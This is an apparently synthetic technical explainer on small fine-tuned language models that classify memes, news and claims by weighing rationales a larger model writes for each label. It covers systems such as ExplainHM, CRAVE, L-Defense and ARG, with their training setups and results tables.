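# Small language models as judges of generated rationales: how they are built, trained and checked

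## What a rationale-reading judge is

A rationale-reading judge is a small language model that classifies items with the help of arguments from a larger model. The larger model, called the generator, writes a short text for each possible answer, called a rationale, arguing that the answer is correct. The judge then reads the item and its rationales and picks an answer. Developers train the judge on examples with known answers. Researchers have built such systems to detect harmful memes and fake news and to check factual claims.

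In an invented example, the claim is "No point on the Earth's surface is farther from the Earth's centre than the summit of Mount Everest." A developer prompts the generator twice. Asked to explain why the claim is true, the generator writes, "Everest rises 8,849 metres above sea level, more than any other mountain. The higher a summit stands, the farther it is from the centre, so no other point can be farther away." Asked to explain why the claim is false, it writes, "The Earth bulges at the equator, where sea level is about 21 kilometres farther from the centre than at the poles. Chimborazo in Ecuador is only 6,263 metres high, but it stands almost on the equator, and its summit is about two kilometres farther out than Everest's." The small judge reads the claim and both texts and outputs "false", which is correct.

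Written as a function, the design is

label = f(item, rationale 1, ..., rationale k)

where f is the small judge and k is the number of rationales, two in the Everest case. Developers find f by training on items whose true labels are known, each with its rationales attached. A training example holds only the right label. Nothing in it marks the step where the bad argument fails, so the judge has to pick up from labels alone which arguments to give weight to.

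In *CRAVE* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a claim-checking system that works much like the Everest example, the function returns an explanation as well as a label. The explanation is the rationale for the label the judge picked. A user who asked about Everest would see the verdict "false" and the text about Chimborazo.

Some systems do not tie each rationale to a label. *Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the small model two rationales for each news item, one about writing style and one about common sense, and does not assign either one a label to argue for. Writing one rationale per label has the advantage that the judge always gets an argument for the right answer, but it also gets one for every wrong answer.

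### Models, training and scores

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. RoBERTa-base, a common choice for the small judge, has about 125 million (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020, *NILE*). The image-reading model LLaVA, which has served as a generator, has 13 billion, roughly a hundred times as many. There is no agreed border between small and large, but Hu and colleagues note that researchers generally count BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, as small and the GPT-3 family as large.

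Developers can get a language model to perform a task by prompting it or fine-tuning it. Prompting means writing an instruction, perhaps with a few solved examples, without changing the model's parameters. Prompting without solved examples is called "zero-shot" prompting. Fine-tuning means training the model further on labelled examples of the task, which changes its parameters. In this design, developers usually prompt the generator and fine-tune the judge.

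The two main types of small judge are encoders and encoder-decoder models. An encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, turns the input text into lists of numbers, and an added classification layer turns those into a probability for each label. An encoder-decoder model, such as T5, also has a decoder that generates text, so it gives its answer as a word, such as "harmful" or "harmless".

Fine-tuning usually adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total cross-entropy loss over all examples. The loss on each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. If the judge gives "false" a probability of 0.8 on the Everest claim, the loss is 0.22. If it gives "false" only 0.2, the loss is 1.61, so confident mistakes add the most to the total.

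Accuracy, the share of items that a model labels correctly, can be high even if the model never detects the rarer label. One test set in *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) contains 230 harmless memes and 124 harmful ones, so a program that always answered "harmless" would reach 65% accuracy. The F1 score for a label exposes this failure by combining precision (how many of the items given that label actually belong to it) with recall (how many of the items that belong to it are given that label). It is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The always-harmless program gets an F1 of 0.79 for "harmless" and zero for "harmful", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.39.

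### Designs that it resembles

The simplest alternative is a fine-tuned classifier that sees only the item, label = f(item). Given only the Everest claim, it can use patterns in how false claims tend to read and any relevant facts it learned in pretraining. A model with 125 million parameters may not have learned about Chimborazo. Hu and colleagues make the same criticism of BERT, which struggles with news items that require knowledge outside the text it learned from. The item-only classifier is also the natural baseline for measuring any gain from rationales.

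A large model can also decide alone, from a prompt. It is much more likely than a small model to know about the equatorial bulge. But its parameters have not been adjusted to the task, and the boundary of a label like "harmful" is wherever the people who labelled the data drew it. A recent variant, the typed decision model, writes no text and returns a probability for each option the user supplies. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tests several, including Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026.

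Other models write their own explanation before answering. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters to run a series of checks on a claim and then label it real or fake. The same model writes the reasoning and gives the verdict, and it doesn't argue the other side. This approach is a serious alternative to a rationale-reading judge. On three of four misinformation test sets, the 4-billion-parameter model was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.2, which was prompted and is more than twenty times larger (92.3% against 89.1% on one of them).

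"Judge" is also a common name for models that grade writing. Lin and colleagues used one of these too, having GPT-4 score explanations of memes from 1 to 5 for readability, soundness, persuasiveness and other qualities. Such a score describes the text, whereas the small judge's output describes the item. The argument that Everest is the farthest point might well score high for readability because it is short, clear and easy to follow, even though the claim is false.

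### Why divide the work

The case for the design started with a small model beating a large one at detecting fake news. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a Chinese and an English dataset, using four styles of prompt, and compared it with a BERT model that they had fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled articles. The best prompt gave GPT-3.5 a macro-F1 of 0.725 in Chinese and 0.702 in English, while BERT scored 0.753 and 0.765. Yet many of GPT-3.5's explanations were informative, and Hu and colleagues concluded that it was good at analysing the news but bad at weighing its own analyses to reach a verdict.

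They also estimated how much they could gain by weighing the answers better. They combined BERT's answers with two sets from GPT-3.5, one based on writing style and one on common sense. A majority vote scored 0.735 and 0.724, worse than BERT alone. A hypothetical selector that chose the right answer whenever any of the three gave it scored 0.908 and 0.878. That ceiling is less impressive than it looks, because on a two-way question at least one of three coin flips is right 87.5% of the time. The vote's failure is better evidence that something has to learn when to rely on the large model's analyses if they are to help.

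Comparisons using models newer than GPT-3.5 point broadly the same way. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small models were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency. The four tasks involved sorting reviews by sentiment and texts by topic. Each item contained everything needed to classify it, so the results are weak evidence about fact-checking. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) sorted records of terrorist attacks into nine categories, and no zero-shot large model matched any of the three fine-tuned models. The best commercial model was right 66% of the time and made about twice as many errors as the fine-tuned models.

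A small model's advantage depends on the task and on how many labelled examples are available. Iqbal and colleagues counted how many DeBERTa-v3-large, a fine-tuned encoder, needed before it beat Jev. It needed 100 to 250 on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on a set of requests to a digital assistant. On another such set, CLINC150, it never clearly beat Jev, even with all the training data. Hate speech is the closest of these tasks to what rationale-reading judges do, which is encouraging for the design. Still, stronger general-purpose models have since overtaken GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the claim that large models classify worse needs rechecking with each generation.

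A stronger reason to use a small judge is that it needs less computation. Lin and colleagues could run all their experiments on a single graphics processor, and a team can retrain a model of that size whenever its labels or rules change. But the generator still has to write a rationale for every label of every new item, which uses up much of the computation saved. Hu and colleagues dealt with this by training a second small model to imitate the first without seeing any rationales.

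Finally, the chosen rationale gives users an argument for the verdict. A content moderator who has to defend removing a meme will find a paragraph about its hidden meaning more useful than a probability. Lin and colleagues asked ten people to label 100 memes, who averaged 58.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 77.5% when the same people saw the same memes again with a rationale for each side, though some of that gain may come from seeing the memes twice. The rationale also may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

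### Convincing and wrong

The central difficulty is that a generator instructed to defend a label will do so whether or not the label is correct. In the Everest example, the rationale for "true" starts from a correct height and a correct ranking. Its one mistake is to treat height above sea level as distance from the Earth's centre, and a judge without information about the equatorial bulge cannot catch it. Such a judge can only compare the two rationales and rely on what it learned in training about arguments that accompanied correct labels.

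Real systems make errors of this kind. Hu and colleagues describe a fake report that China's 18th National Congress had lowered the marriage age to 18. GPT-3.5 labelled the report real, and its explanation was that Chinese law already allowed marriage at 18, when the law required men to be 22 and women 20. In a sample of GPT-3.5's explanations, verdicts were least accurate when the explanation relied on remembered facts. Lin and colleagues describe a meme that mocks people with intellectual disabilities through the line "our dad is a potato farmer". The rationale for labelling the meme harmless presented it as a warm joke between siblings about their father's job, and the small judge accepted that rationale.

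The design can work only if rationales for wrong answers are usually recognisably weaker than rationales for correct ones. Zheng and colleagues report that rationales for correct answers are typically fuller and more reasonable. But the judge has to detect this difference with less knowledge than the generator has, and a more capable generator may well write better arguments for wrong answers too.

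### How the design developed

The line of work began with *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which collected human explanations for a large set of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one model to write an explanation and another to choose the label from that explanation alone. Together the two models reached 81.7% accuracy, against 84.0% for a model that chose the label first and explained it afterwards. They also found that a model could recover the label from a human explanation 96.8% of the time without seeing the sentences. Kumar and Talukdar objected that the first model must work out the right label before it can explain it, and that the wording of the explanation may then simply reveal the label to the second model. Their system, NILE, therefore wrote an explanation for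 every label, and a RoBERTa-base model read them all and chose between the labels. In 2024 Lin and colleagues applied the idea to memes with ExplainHM, which used a prompted large model in place of NILE's specially trained explanation writers and a "tunable language model" as the judge. CRAVE (2025) used rationales that draw on passages from Wikipedia. Later work on fake news uses looser forms of the design. *FactGuard* (2025) gives a small model a large model's common-sense reading of Chinese and English news, and *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each article with one background text from GPT-4o that argues for neither label.

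## Generating the rationales

The simplest way to get a rationale is to ask the generator for a verdict and an explanation. This takes one call per item, but the judge then gets arguments only for the verdict the generator chose. A model that wrongly picks Everest as the summit farthest from Earth's centre would cite its height of 8,849 metres and leave out Chimborazo. Lin and colleagues describe a harmful meme that compares Jesus to a scarecrow. When asked directly whether the meme was harmful, LLaVA tended to call it a playful comparison and miss the religious background.

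Prompting once per label makes the generator produce the argument it would otherwise have skipped. Zheng and colleagues give another reason for doing this when the generator works from source passages. The passages often support opposing views, which can confuse a model that has to summarise them without being told which side to support.

The number of calls grows with the number of labels, so some systems generate fewer rationales than labels. *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents L-Defense, which generates only two explanations, one for "false" and one for "true", even on a dataset with six grades of truth from "pants-fire" to "true". A small judge then places the claim on the six-grade scale.

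*RoE-FND* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two approaches. Its generator first analyses a news item three times without being given a verdict, and the system keeps the majority verdict. A second prompt then presents the opposite verdict as if it were the known answer and asks for an analysis that leads to it. A prompted model, rather than a fine-tuned judge, chooses between the two. When Yang and colleagues removed the opposing analysis, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.5% on a set of Chinese claims called CHEF, and by 8.8 and 9.8 points on two English sets. Some of that drop may have occurred because RoE-FND uses the point on which the two analyses disagree to look up advice drawn from past mistakes, which it can't do with only one analysis.

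### Assigning and naming the label

For ExplainHM, Lin and colleagues gave LLaVA-13B each meme's image, its text and a label, and asked it to use background knowledge to write a "streamlined explanation" of how the meme's harmfulness "is reasoned as" that label. They did this twice for every meme, once with the label "harmless" and once with "harmful". They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 so that the same prompt would always produce the same text, and capped each rationale at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). They call the procedure a debate, but it has only one turn and neither rationale replies to the other.

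L-Defense offers weak evidence that the assigned label matters. Its generator gets a set of sentences favouring each side as well as the label to argue for. Dropping the label from the prompt lowered macro-F1 from 60.12 to 55.98 on RAWFC, a set of claims from the fact-checking site Snopes that are false, half true or true. The evidence is weak because the test set has only 200 claims, so the difference comes to about eight of them, and because Wang, Yang and colleagues report the best of ten runs.

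A developer must also decide whether the rationale may state its label. The LLaVA prompt allows this, and many of the rationales contain a phrase like "is considered harmful because". Lin and colleagues also built a version with GPT-3.5 as the generator. They kept the same temperature and length cap but told GPT-3.5 to argue "without explicitly indicating the label". Because GPT-3.5 could not see images, LLaVA described the picture for it.

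If a single free rationale states a label, it reveals the generator's verdict to the judge. To address this problem, Kumar and Talukdar had NILE write an explanation for every label. With per-label rationales, a stated label reveals only which side a text supports. Banning the label word does not fully prevent this leakage, since a text's tone can also reveal its side.

ExplainHM performed about as well with either generator. Accuracy was 87.0% with LLaVA and 86.2% with GPT-3.5 on memes about COVID-19, and 75.6% and 76.6%, respectively, on Facebook's hateful memes. The two setups differed in the generator and its access to the image as well as in the instruction, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of banning stated labels. The results do suggest that a judge doesn't need rationales to state a label.

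### Memory or retrieved evidence

ExplainHM's generators write rationales from what they learned in training, without retrieving sources. This suits memes, whose meaning depends on shared culture and often can't be looked up. It is riskier for factual claims, as GPT-3.5's mistake about the Chinese marriage age showed.

CRAVE therefore searches Wikipedia before it writes anything. For an invented claim such as "The director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati", searching for the claim's words could miss the article that matters most, because the claim never names the director. CRAVE has a large model write and answer a series of questions to identify such unnamed people and things, here Steven Spielberg. It then takes the first two paragraphs of the Wikipedia article on each one, along with other paragraphs that share important words with the claim. The same passages go into the prompt for "true"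 and the prompt for "false".

Zheng and colleagues tested CRAVE on two datasets, FEVEROUS and HOVER. HOVER claims require facts from several places and are sorted by the number of steps, or "hops", needed to check them. CRAVE's search found 64% of the passages that annotators had marked as necessary for two-hop claims, 59% for four-hop claims and 83% for FEVEROUS. The missing passages lowered its accuracy. CRAVE was right on 75.0% of FEVEROUS claims when it relied on its own search and on 93.6% when it was trained and tested with the annotators' passages. None of the changes in prompt wording described here affects accuracy on FEVEROUS nearly as much.

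L-Defense also gives each side its own evidence. It starts from unvetted news reports about a claim, and more of these may repeat a popular falsehood than refute it. Wang, Yang and colleagues give an example in which three reports briefly support or just repeat a false claim about salt and cancer, while one refutes it in detail. A system that followed the majority would judge the claim true.

To avoid that, a RoBERTa-base model gives every sentence in the reports two scores, one for how strongly it supports "true" and one for "false". The model learns from labels on whole claims, not on individual sentences. It adjusts the scores until their totals match the claim's label, with all the weight on "false" for a false claim and an even split for a half-true one. The ten highest-scoring sentences for each side go into the prompt for that side's explanation, with a warning that they are "mixed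 with noise". A larger RoBERTa model then reads the claim and both explanations and gives the verdict.

L-Defense reached a macro-F1 of 61.20 on RAWFC with GPT-3.5 as its generator, and 60.12 with the much smaller Llama 2 7B. The best competing system, a fine-tuned LLaMA model with web search, scored 55.65. Choosing the sentences well seems to matter, since the Llama 2 version scored 56.35 with random sentences from the same reports and 52.51 with none.

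When retrieval finds nothing about a claim, the missing evidence can be used as an argument for "false", whatever the right label is. L-Defense used this argument against a true report that lions had eaten a suspected poacher near Kruger National Park, because none of the selected sentences described the incident. The judge still labelled that claim correctly, but it mislabelled a half-true claim about Apple slowing down old iPhones, where the explanation for "false" also rested on missing evidence.

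### Which aspects to cover

CRAVE's prompt lists four aspects that each rationale must cover:

- direct evidence, meaning facts in the passages that support or refute the claim
- semantic relations, meaning connections between the meanings of words and sentences
- linguistic patterns, such as contrasts and causal connectives
- logic, meaning what follows from the passages beyond what they state

Zheng and colleagues tested the list by removing one aspect at a time, then all of them. They measured how often the large model itself picked the right label after reading both rationales. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

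| Aspects in the prompt | HOVER, two-hop | HOVER, three-hop | HOVER, four-hop | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 68.12 | 57.09 | 58.42 | 69.37 |
| No direct evidence | 66.07 | 58.35 | 55.49 | 67.65 |
| No semantic relations | 65.01 | 56.19 | 57.80 | 69.31 |
| No linguistic patterns | 64.56 | 56.29 | 58.71 | 68.87 |
| No logic | 66.61 | 58.43 | 58.53 | 68.99 |
| None | 64.27 | 56.14 | 55.32 | 66.65 |

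The full list of aspects beat the free prompt on all four sets, by between 0.95 and 3.85 points, so some structure appears to help. The evidence for these particular aspects is weaker. On three-hop claims, accuracy rose when Zheng and colleagues dropped either direct evidence or logic, though they concluded that direct evidence matters most and logic least. The gain was at most 25 of 1,835 claims and may be chance, but many of the differences behind their ranking are just as small. On two-hop claims, dropping linguistic patterns lowered accuracy more than dropping direct evidence did.

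The test also doesn't include the small judge. What helps a large model choose between two texts may not help a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which can process only a few hundred words at once and may miss the end of a long rationale.

### Whether true labels get better arguments

Per-label rationales rest on the assumption that true labels usually get better arguments. Suppose a judge knows nothing about the subject and always picks the rationale that looks better. With two labels, its accuracy is then

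accuracy = P(the rationale for the true label looks better than the other one)

If the generator writes equally convincing rationales for both sides, that probability is 50% and the rationales are useless to such a judge. A real judge also reads the item and learns from training examples, so it can do somewhat better.

Wang, Yang and colleagues checked the assumption by having ChatGPT rate L-Defense's explanations from 1 to 5. For true claims, the explanation for "true" averaged 4.45 for soundness and the one for "false" 3.92. For false claims, the explanation for "false" also scored higher on soundness, but by less (4.21 to 3.88), and its lead on informativeness was only 4.06 to 3.95. These are averages, so they don't show how often the explanation for the wrong side scored higher. Using ChatGPT as the rater is also a problem, because it may mark down the argument for a false claim using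 facts from its training, which a small judge often can't do.

Lin and colleagues noticed something similar with memes. In a few cases where the annotators' label was wrong or disputable, LLaVA could not make a clear argument for it and fell back on vague statements, for example that the meme "seems to be promoting a harmful and potentially harmful message". They took this as a sign that the method can cope with bad labels in its data. However, they give no count, and in one of their own examples LLaVA failed to argue for a correct label. The example is a racist meme that pairs a picture of a boy with cotton candy with the caption "you mean i don't have to pick it?!?". Told to explain why the meme was harmful, LLaVA missed the allusion to picking cotton and wrote that the meme was "harmless, fun".

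A weak argument suggests that the generator had difficulty defending a position, but the position may still be true. The assumption that weak arguments indicate false positions should fail when the generator misunderstands the item, or when the label depends on where a moderation policy sets its threshold, since both sides may then have good arguments. The most serious concern is that a stronger generator could argue either side well, though it would also understand more items, which helps the true side. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger, and the generators in these two systems were far weaker than current ones.

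In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue more persuasively for positions they say they hold. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their positions on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's position stayed the same after rewording. The models then argued both for and against their own positions, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. All four were more persuasive when arguing for their stated positions. The most persuasive model, o3, also showed the largest advantage when it argued unopposed, so greater skill did not remove the difference.

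A second test gave the opposite result. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own position, and consistently rated the arguments against that position as clearer and more relevant. They also tended to cite more evidence.

Neither result is about truth, since the questions had no right answers. Haiku's own opinions may also partly explain the first result. Haiku picked the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs played a large part. If those beliefs match the debaters', arguments for the debaters' positions would win even if those arguments were no better. The second result should worry developers more, because a small judge that lacks the relevant knowledge may have to rely mostly on how clear an argument is and how relevant it seems.

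Studies of questions with right answers are more encouraging. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated causal reasoning problems, and the debates corrected wrong answers far more often than they replaced right answers with wrong ones. But each model argued for an answer it had reached itself, whereas a generator in this design argues for whatever label it is given. Qwen3's answers also tended to look more convincing to non-experts, even when they were wrong.

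*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models were less likely to accept a counterargument when their original answer was correct. In a sample of 319 disagreements, another model scored both arguments on a 25-point scale. Counterarguments that the models accepted scored on average 0.89 points higher than the original argument, and those they rejected scored 2.58 points lower. Better arguments tended to win, but the models choosing between them could also use knowledge that a small judge lacks.

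Coherent arguments for wrong answers are easy to generate. *Who Flips?* (2026) needed many of them to test whether models abandon correct answers, and it used model-written arguments because human-written ones are hard to collect at scale.

### Wrong reasoning as training material

Some developers make use of a model's ability to argue well for a wrong answer. In *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) give Llama 3 70B a news item with its true label and ask for a "positive reasoning" that supports the label and a "negative reasoning" that is deliberately wrong. For a true report that the White House was lit in rainbow colours after the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage, the model wrote a negative reasoning that suggested a political distraction and cited a lack of credible sources.

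Llama 3 also checks the texts. It first rates the item's credibility from 0 to 100, then rates it again given each text. For a fake item, the positive reasoning should lower the score and the negative reasoning should raise it. If a text fails, Llama 3 rewrites it, up to a set number of attempts. The procedure thus selects for wrong arguments that persuade Llama 3. This check is fallible, since Llama 3 labelled only 76.9% of items correctly on PolitiFact, one of the test sets.

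A small model built from two BERT encoders then learns to tell the two kinds of reasoning apart. It turns the news item and the reasoning into lists of numbers and compares them by their cosine, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The loss for each pair is

1 − cos(news, reasoning) if the reasoning is positive

max(0, cos(news, reasoning) − d) if the reasoning is negative

where d is a margin fixed in advance. Training therefore pulls an item towards the reasoning that fits it and pushes it away from the reasoning that doesn't.

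This model can't be used on new items, because Llama 3 needs the true label to write the texts. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained another BERT model to imitate it from the news text alone. The imitator was 85.7% accurate on PolitiFact, against 82.5% for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT model. On two sets of Twitter posts, it scored 95.8% against 91.8%, and 97.1% against 92.0%. It is unclear how much the wrong reasoning contributed to these gains, because the ablations switch off parts of the loss that use both kinds of reasoning, and none removes the wrong reasoning alone. The imitator takes no rationales as input, so it has none to show a user.

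RoE-FND collects wrong reasoning that the generator produces without being asked for it. When the generator's free analysis of a training item reaches the wrong verdict, the system reveals the true label in a second prompt and requests a new analysis. It then uses another prompt to compare the two analyses and turn the main difference into a line of advice, such as focusing on a post's underlying meaning instead of its dramatic wording. The system keeps the advice only if adding it to the original prompt corrects the mistake. For a new item, it retrieves the three most relevant pieces of advice and scores the opposing analyses against them.

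When Yang and colleagues stored the analyses as examples, without the advice, accuracy on CHEF fell from 82.8% to 61.0%. In that system, examples of reasoning were much less useful than a statement of where the wrong reasoning had failed.

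## Building the input and training the judge

Once the generator has written its rationales, the developer has to fit them into the small judge's limited input. ExplainHM's judge and CRAVE's RoBERTa encoder each read at most 512 tokens, and two long rationales alone can fill that.

The developer also has to decide whether to give the small judge the large model's verdict. ExplainHM and CRAVE both do. In each system, the large model reads the two finished rationales and picks a label, and the small judge receives this preliminary verdict as a hint. The systems differ in how they join the texts and how they pass the hint to the judge.

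### ExplainHM's single input

Lin and colleagues get the preliminary verdict by showing LLaVA the meme again, this time with both rationales, and asking whether it is harmless or harmful. They then string the texts together:

input = [meme text, rationale 1, rationale 2]

Rationale 1 argues for LLaVA's verdict. If LLaVA picks "harmful", the rationale for "harmful" comes first. The input does not include the verdict, so only the order of the rationales indicates it.

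The judge can detect this order because its base model, T5, uses the relative positions of tokens. In each encoder layer, every token takes in information from the other tokens, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. T5 learns from data how to adjust these weights according to how far apart two tokens are and which comes first. For a token in the meme text, it can therefore weight the rationale that follows directly differently from the one after it. If the nearer rationale argues that the meme is harmful, the judge can use that position to identify LLaVA's verdict as "harmful".

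A fixed order carries no such information, and Lin and colleagues found that it then matters little which rationale comes first. Accuracy on the COVID-19 memes was 85.6% with the harmless rationale always first and 85.0% with the harmful one first. On Facebook's hateful memes, it was 71.4% and 71.0%. The gap was larger on memes about US politics (88.4% and 90.2%), but this was a difference of about six of 355 memes.

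LLaVA's verdict was right on only 56% to 58% of memes in the three datasets, but Lin and colleagues argue that it is still a useful hint because it directs training towards difficult examples. When the verdict is right, a judge that follows the order already has a low loss, so the example changes its parameters little. When the verdict is wrong, the loss is high, and training pushes the judge to detect signs of the mistake in the texts.

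That explanation is incomplete. On a balanced set of memes, a judge that guesses at random has an average loss of 0.69, and one that relies only on the order of the texts, a hint that is right 57% of the time, can lower it to 0.68. The order alone therefore barely reduces the loss, and it can be useful only when combined with the texts' content. Even so, accuracy on the hateful memes was 75.6% with the hint, about four points higher than with a fixed order.

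### Adding the image

Rationales sometimes describe the image incorrectly, so ExplainHM gives the judge the image as well as the rationales. For example, one meme, captioned "Going golfing & ignoring pandemic", puts Donald Trump and an American flag into a well-known photo of a man turning away from his girlfriend to look at another woman. LLaVA's rationale for calling the meme harmless described a boyfriend who would rather watch golf than listen to his girlfriend.

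An image model called CLIP divides the picture, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, into squares of 32 by 32 and turns each square into a list of numbers. CLIP's own parameters stay frozen during training. At every layer of the text encoder, a step called cross-attention lets each text token draw on the squares:

A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

next H = layer(H) + A W

Here H holds one list of 768 numbers for each text token. Multiplying H by a trained matrix gives Q, and multiplying the image features by two others gives K and V. The calculation then works as follows:

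1. The product Q Kᵀ scores how well each token matches each square. Dividing by √d, where d is 384, the length of the lists being compared, keeps the scores from growing too large.
2. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of what the squares contain.
4. Another trained matrix, W, converts the result back to 768 numbers, which the encoder adds to the output of its text layer.

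The token "ignoring", for example, could take most of its image information from the squares that show the woman the man is ignoring. Even with the image, the judge accepted the story about the boyfriend and wrongly labelled the meme harmless.

### Training ExplainHM

The judge is Flan-T5-base, a version of T5 already fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. Its decoder generates the label word, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss on that word. The new cross-attention matrices start from random values, while the rest of the text model starts from its pretrained weights.

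Lin and colleagues train for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, in batches of 32 memes. For the 3,013 COVID-19 training memes, this means about 1,900 parameter updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises steadily over the first tenth of training to a peak of 0.00005 for the COVID-19 memes, 0.0001 for the hateful memes and 0.0005 for the political ones. Because these peaks span a tenfold range, a developer with a new dataset will probably have to search for a good value. The work fits on one V100 graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The results are averages over ten runs.

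Two rationales at the 256-token cap fill the 512-token limit, leaving no room for the meme text at the front. For the hateful memes, Lin and colleagues also add words naming the things and the kinds of people in the picture. Whatever doesn't fit is presumably cut from the end, where the rationale against the preliminary verdict is placed. If that verdict is wrong, the judge may therefore lose part of the rationale for the correct answer, which it needs most.

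### CRAVE's separate inputs

Zheng and colleagues avoid this by pairing each rationale with its own copy of the claim:

v1 = encoder(claim, favoured rationale)

v2 = encoder(claim, other rationale)

The favoured rationale is again the one that argues for the preliminary verdict. One RoBERTa encoder processes both pairs and turns each into a list of numbers, v1 or v2. A classification layer then computes the probabilities of "true" and "false" from each list, giving p1 and p2. The final answer is a weighted average:

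p = w1 p1 + w2 p2, with w1 + w2 = 1

Both weights lie between 0 and 1, and the judge learns them along with its other parameters.

Suppose that the preliminary verdict on a claim is "true" and that w1 is 0.7. The pair containing the rationale for "true" gives the claim a probability of 0.8 of being true, and the other pair gives it 0.3. Then

p(true) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

and the judge answers "true". If the claim really is true, the loss is −ln 0.65, or 0.43. If it is false, the loss is −ln 0.35, or 1.05, and training lowers both probabilities and shifts some weight from w1 to w2.

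The judge's final answer can also differ from the preliminary verdict. If the favoured pair had given a probability of 0.6 and the other pair 0.1, p(true) would be 0.45 and the answer "false", even though the favoured pair indicated "true" and had more than twice the weight of the other.

In this design, the hint acts only through the weights. The encoder receives no information about which rationale the large model preferred, and if w1 and w2 were both 0.5, swapping the rationales would change nothing. The weights are also the same for every claim, so the judge can't learn, for example, that the large model is reliable on geography but unreliable on dates.

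Separate encoding also has a drawback, because the encoder never processes the two rationales together. In the Everest example, the rationale for "false" contains the fact about the equatorial bulge that exposes the mistake in the rationale for "true". A joined input at least allows the judge to connect the two, whereas CRAVE assesses each rationale separately and can only average the results.

### Which arrangement works best

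Zheng and colleagues compared eight ways of arranging the input. They used the annotators' passages, known as gold evidence, so that search quality would not affect the results. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Arrangement | HOVER, two-hop | HOVER, three-hop | HOVER, four-hop | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joined text, cut off at 512 tokens | 74.87 | 74.48 | 72.09 | 92.38 |
| Separate pairs with learned weights (CRAVE) | 77.89 | 75.90 | 72.86 | 93.55 |
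| Favoured rationale only, with self-attention | 77.62 | 75.19 | 71.90 | 93.65 |
| Both rationales, with self-attention | 76.29 | 74.86 | 72.09 | 93.20 |
| Features of the two pairs merged before classification | 76.02 | 75.08 | 73.82 | 92.90 |
| Claim and rationales split, order ignores the verdict | 77.80 | 74.65 | 72.86 | 93.31 |
| Claim and rationales split, order follows the verdict | 77.09 | 73.12 | 69.30 | 93.04 |
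| GPT-2 instead of RoBERTa, joined text up to 1,024 tokens | 72.29 | 69.74 | 67.37 | 93.04 |

Separate weighted pairs beat the joined text on all four sets. The gain on two-hop claims is three points, or 34 of 1,126 claims. Truncating the joined text probably explains part of the gain, but GPT-2 accepts twice as much text and did worst on all three HOVER sets. GPT-2 is also a different kind of model, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input length.

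The preliminary verdict seems to matter much less in CRAVE than in ExplainHM. A version that split the text without using the verdict got one fewer claim right than CRAVE on the two-hop set and matched it on the four-hop set. When Zheng and colleagues used the verdict to set the order in that version, accuracy fell on every set, by as much as 3.6 points. The rationale against the verdict also added little, as a judge given only the rationale the verdict favoured stayed within a point of CRAVE's accuracy on every set.

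Zheng and colleagues report a single run of each arrangement, so differences of a point or less mean little. Developers should probably avoid cutting rationales short, and can choose among the other RoBERTa arrangements by testing them on their task.

### Learning how useful each rationale is

CRAVE uses the same weights for every item, but ARG, a fake news detector that Hu and colleagues published in 2024, computes a weight for each rationale of each news item. GPT-3.5 writes a style rationale and a common-sense rationale for each item and gives a verdict with each rationale.

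One BERT model encodes the news item and another encodes the rationales. Cross-attention then runs in both directions and produces two vectors for each rationale. In one, the news item draws on the rationale. In the other, the rationale draws on the news item. Hu and colleagues add two exercises to the training:

- ARG predicts from the rationale which verdict GPT-3.5 gave, which should teach it to recognise what side a text supports.
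- ARG predicts from the first vector whether that verdict was correct. Hu and colleagues treat a rationale as useful if it led GPT-3.5 to the right answer, so the true labels supply the answers to this exercise.

A small network turns the first vector into a weight, and ARG multiplies the second vector by it. The sum that goes to the final classifier is

f = a·x + b·w1·f1 + c·w2·f2

where x represents the news item, f1 and f2 are the second vectors for the two rationales, and w1 and w2 are their weights for this item. The numbers a, b and c are the same for all items. The total loss adds the exercises to the main task:

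L = L(label) + β1 L(usefulness) + β2 L(GPT-3.5's verdict)

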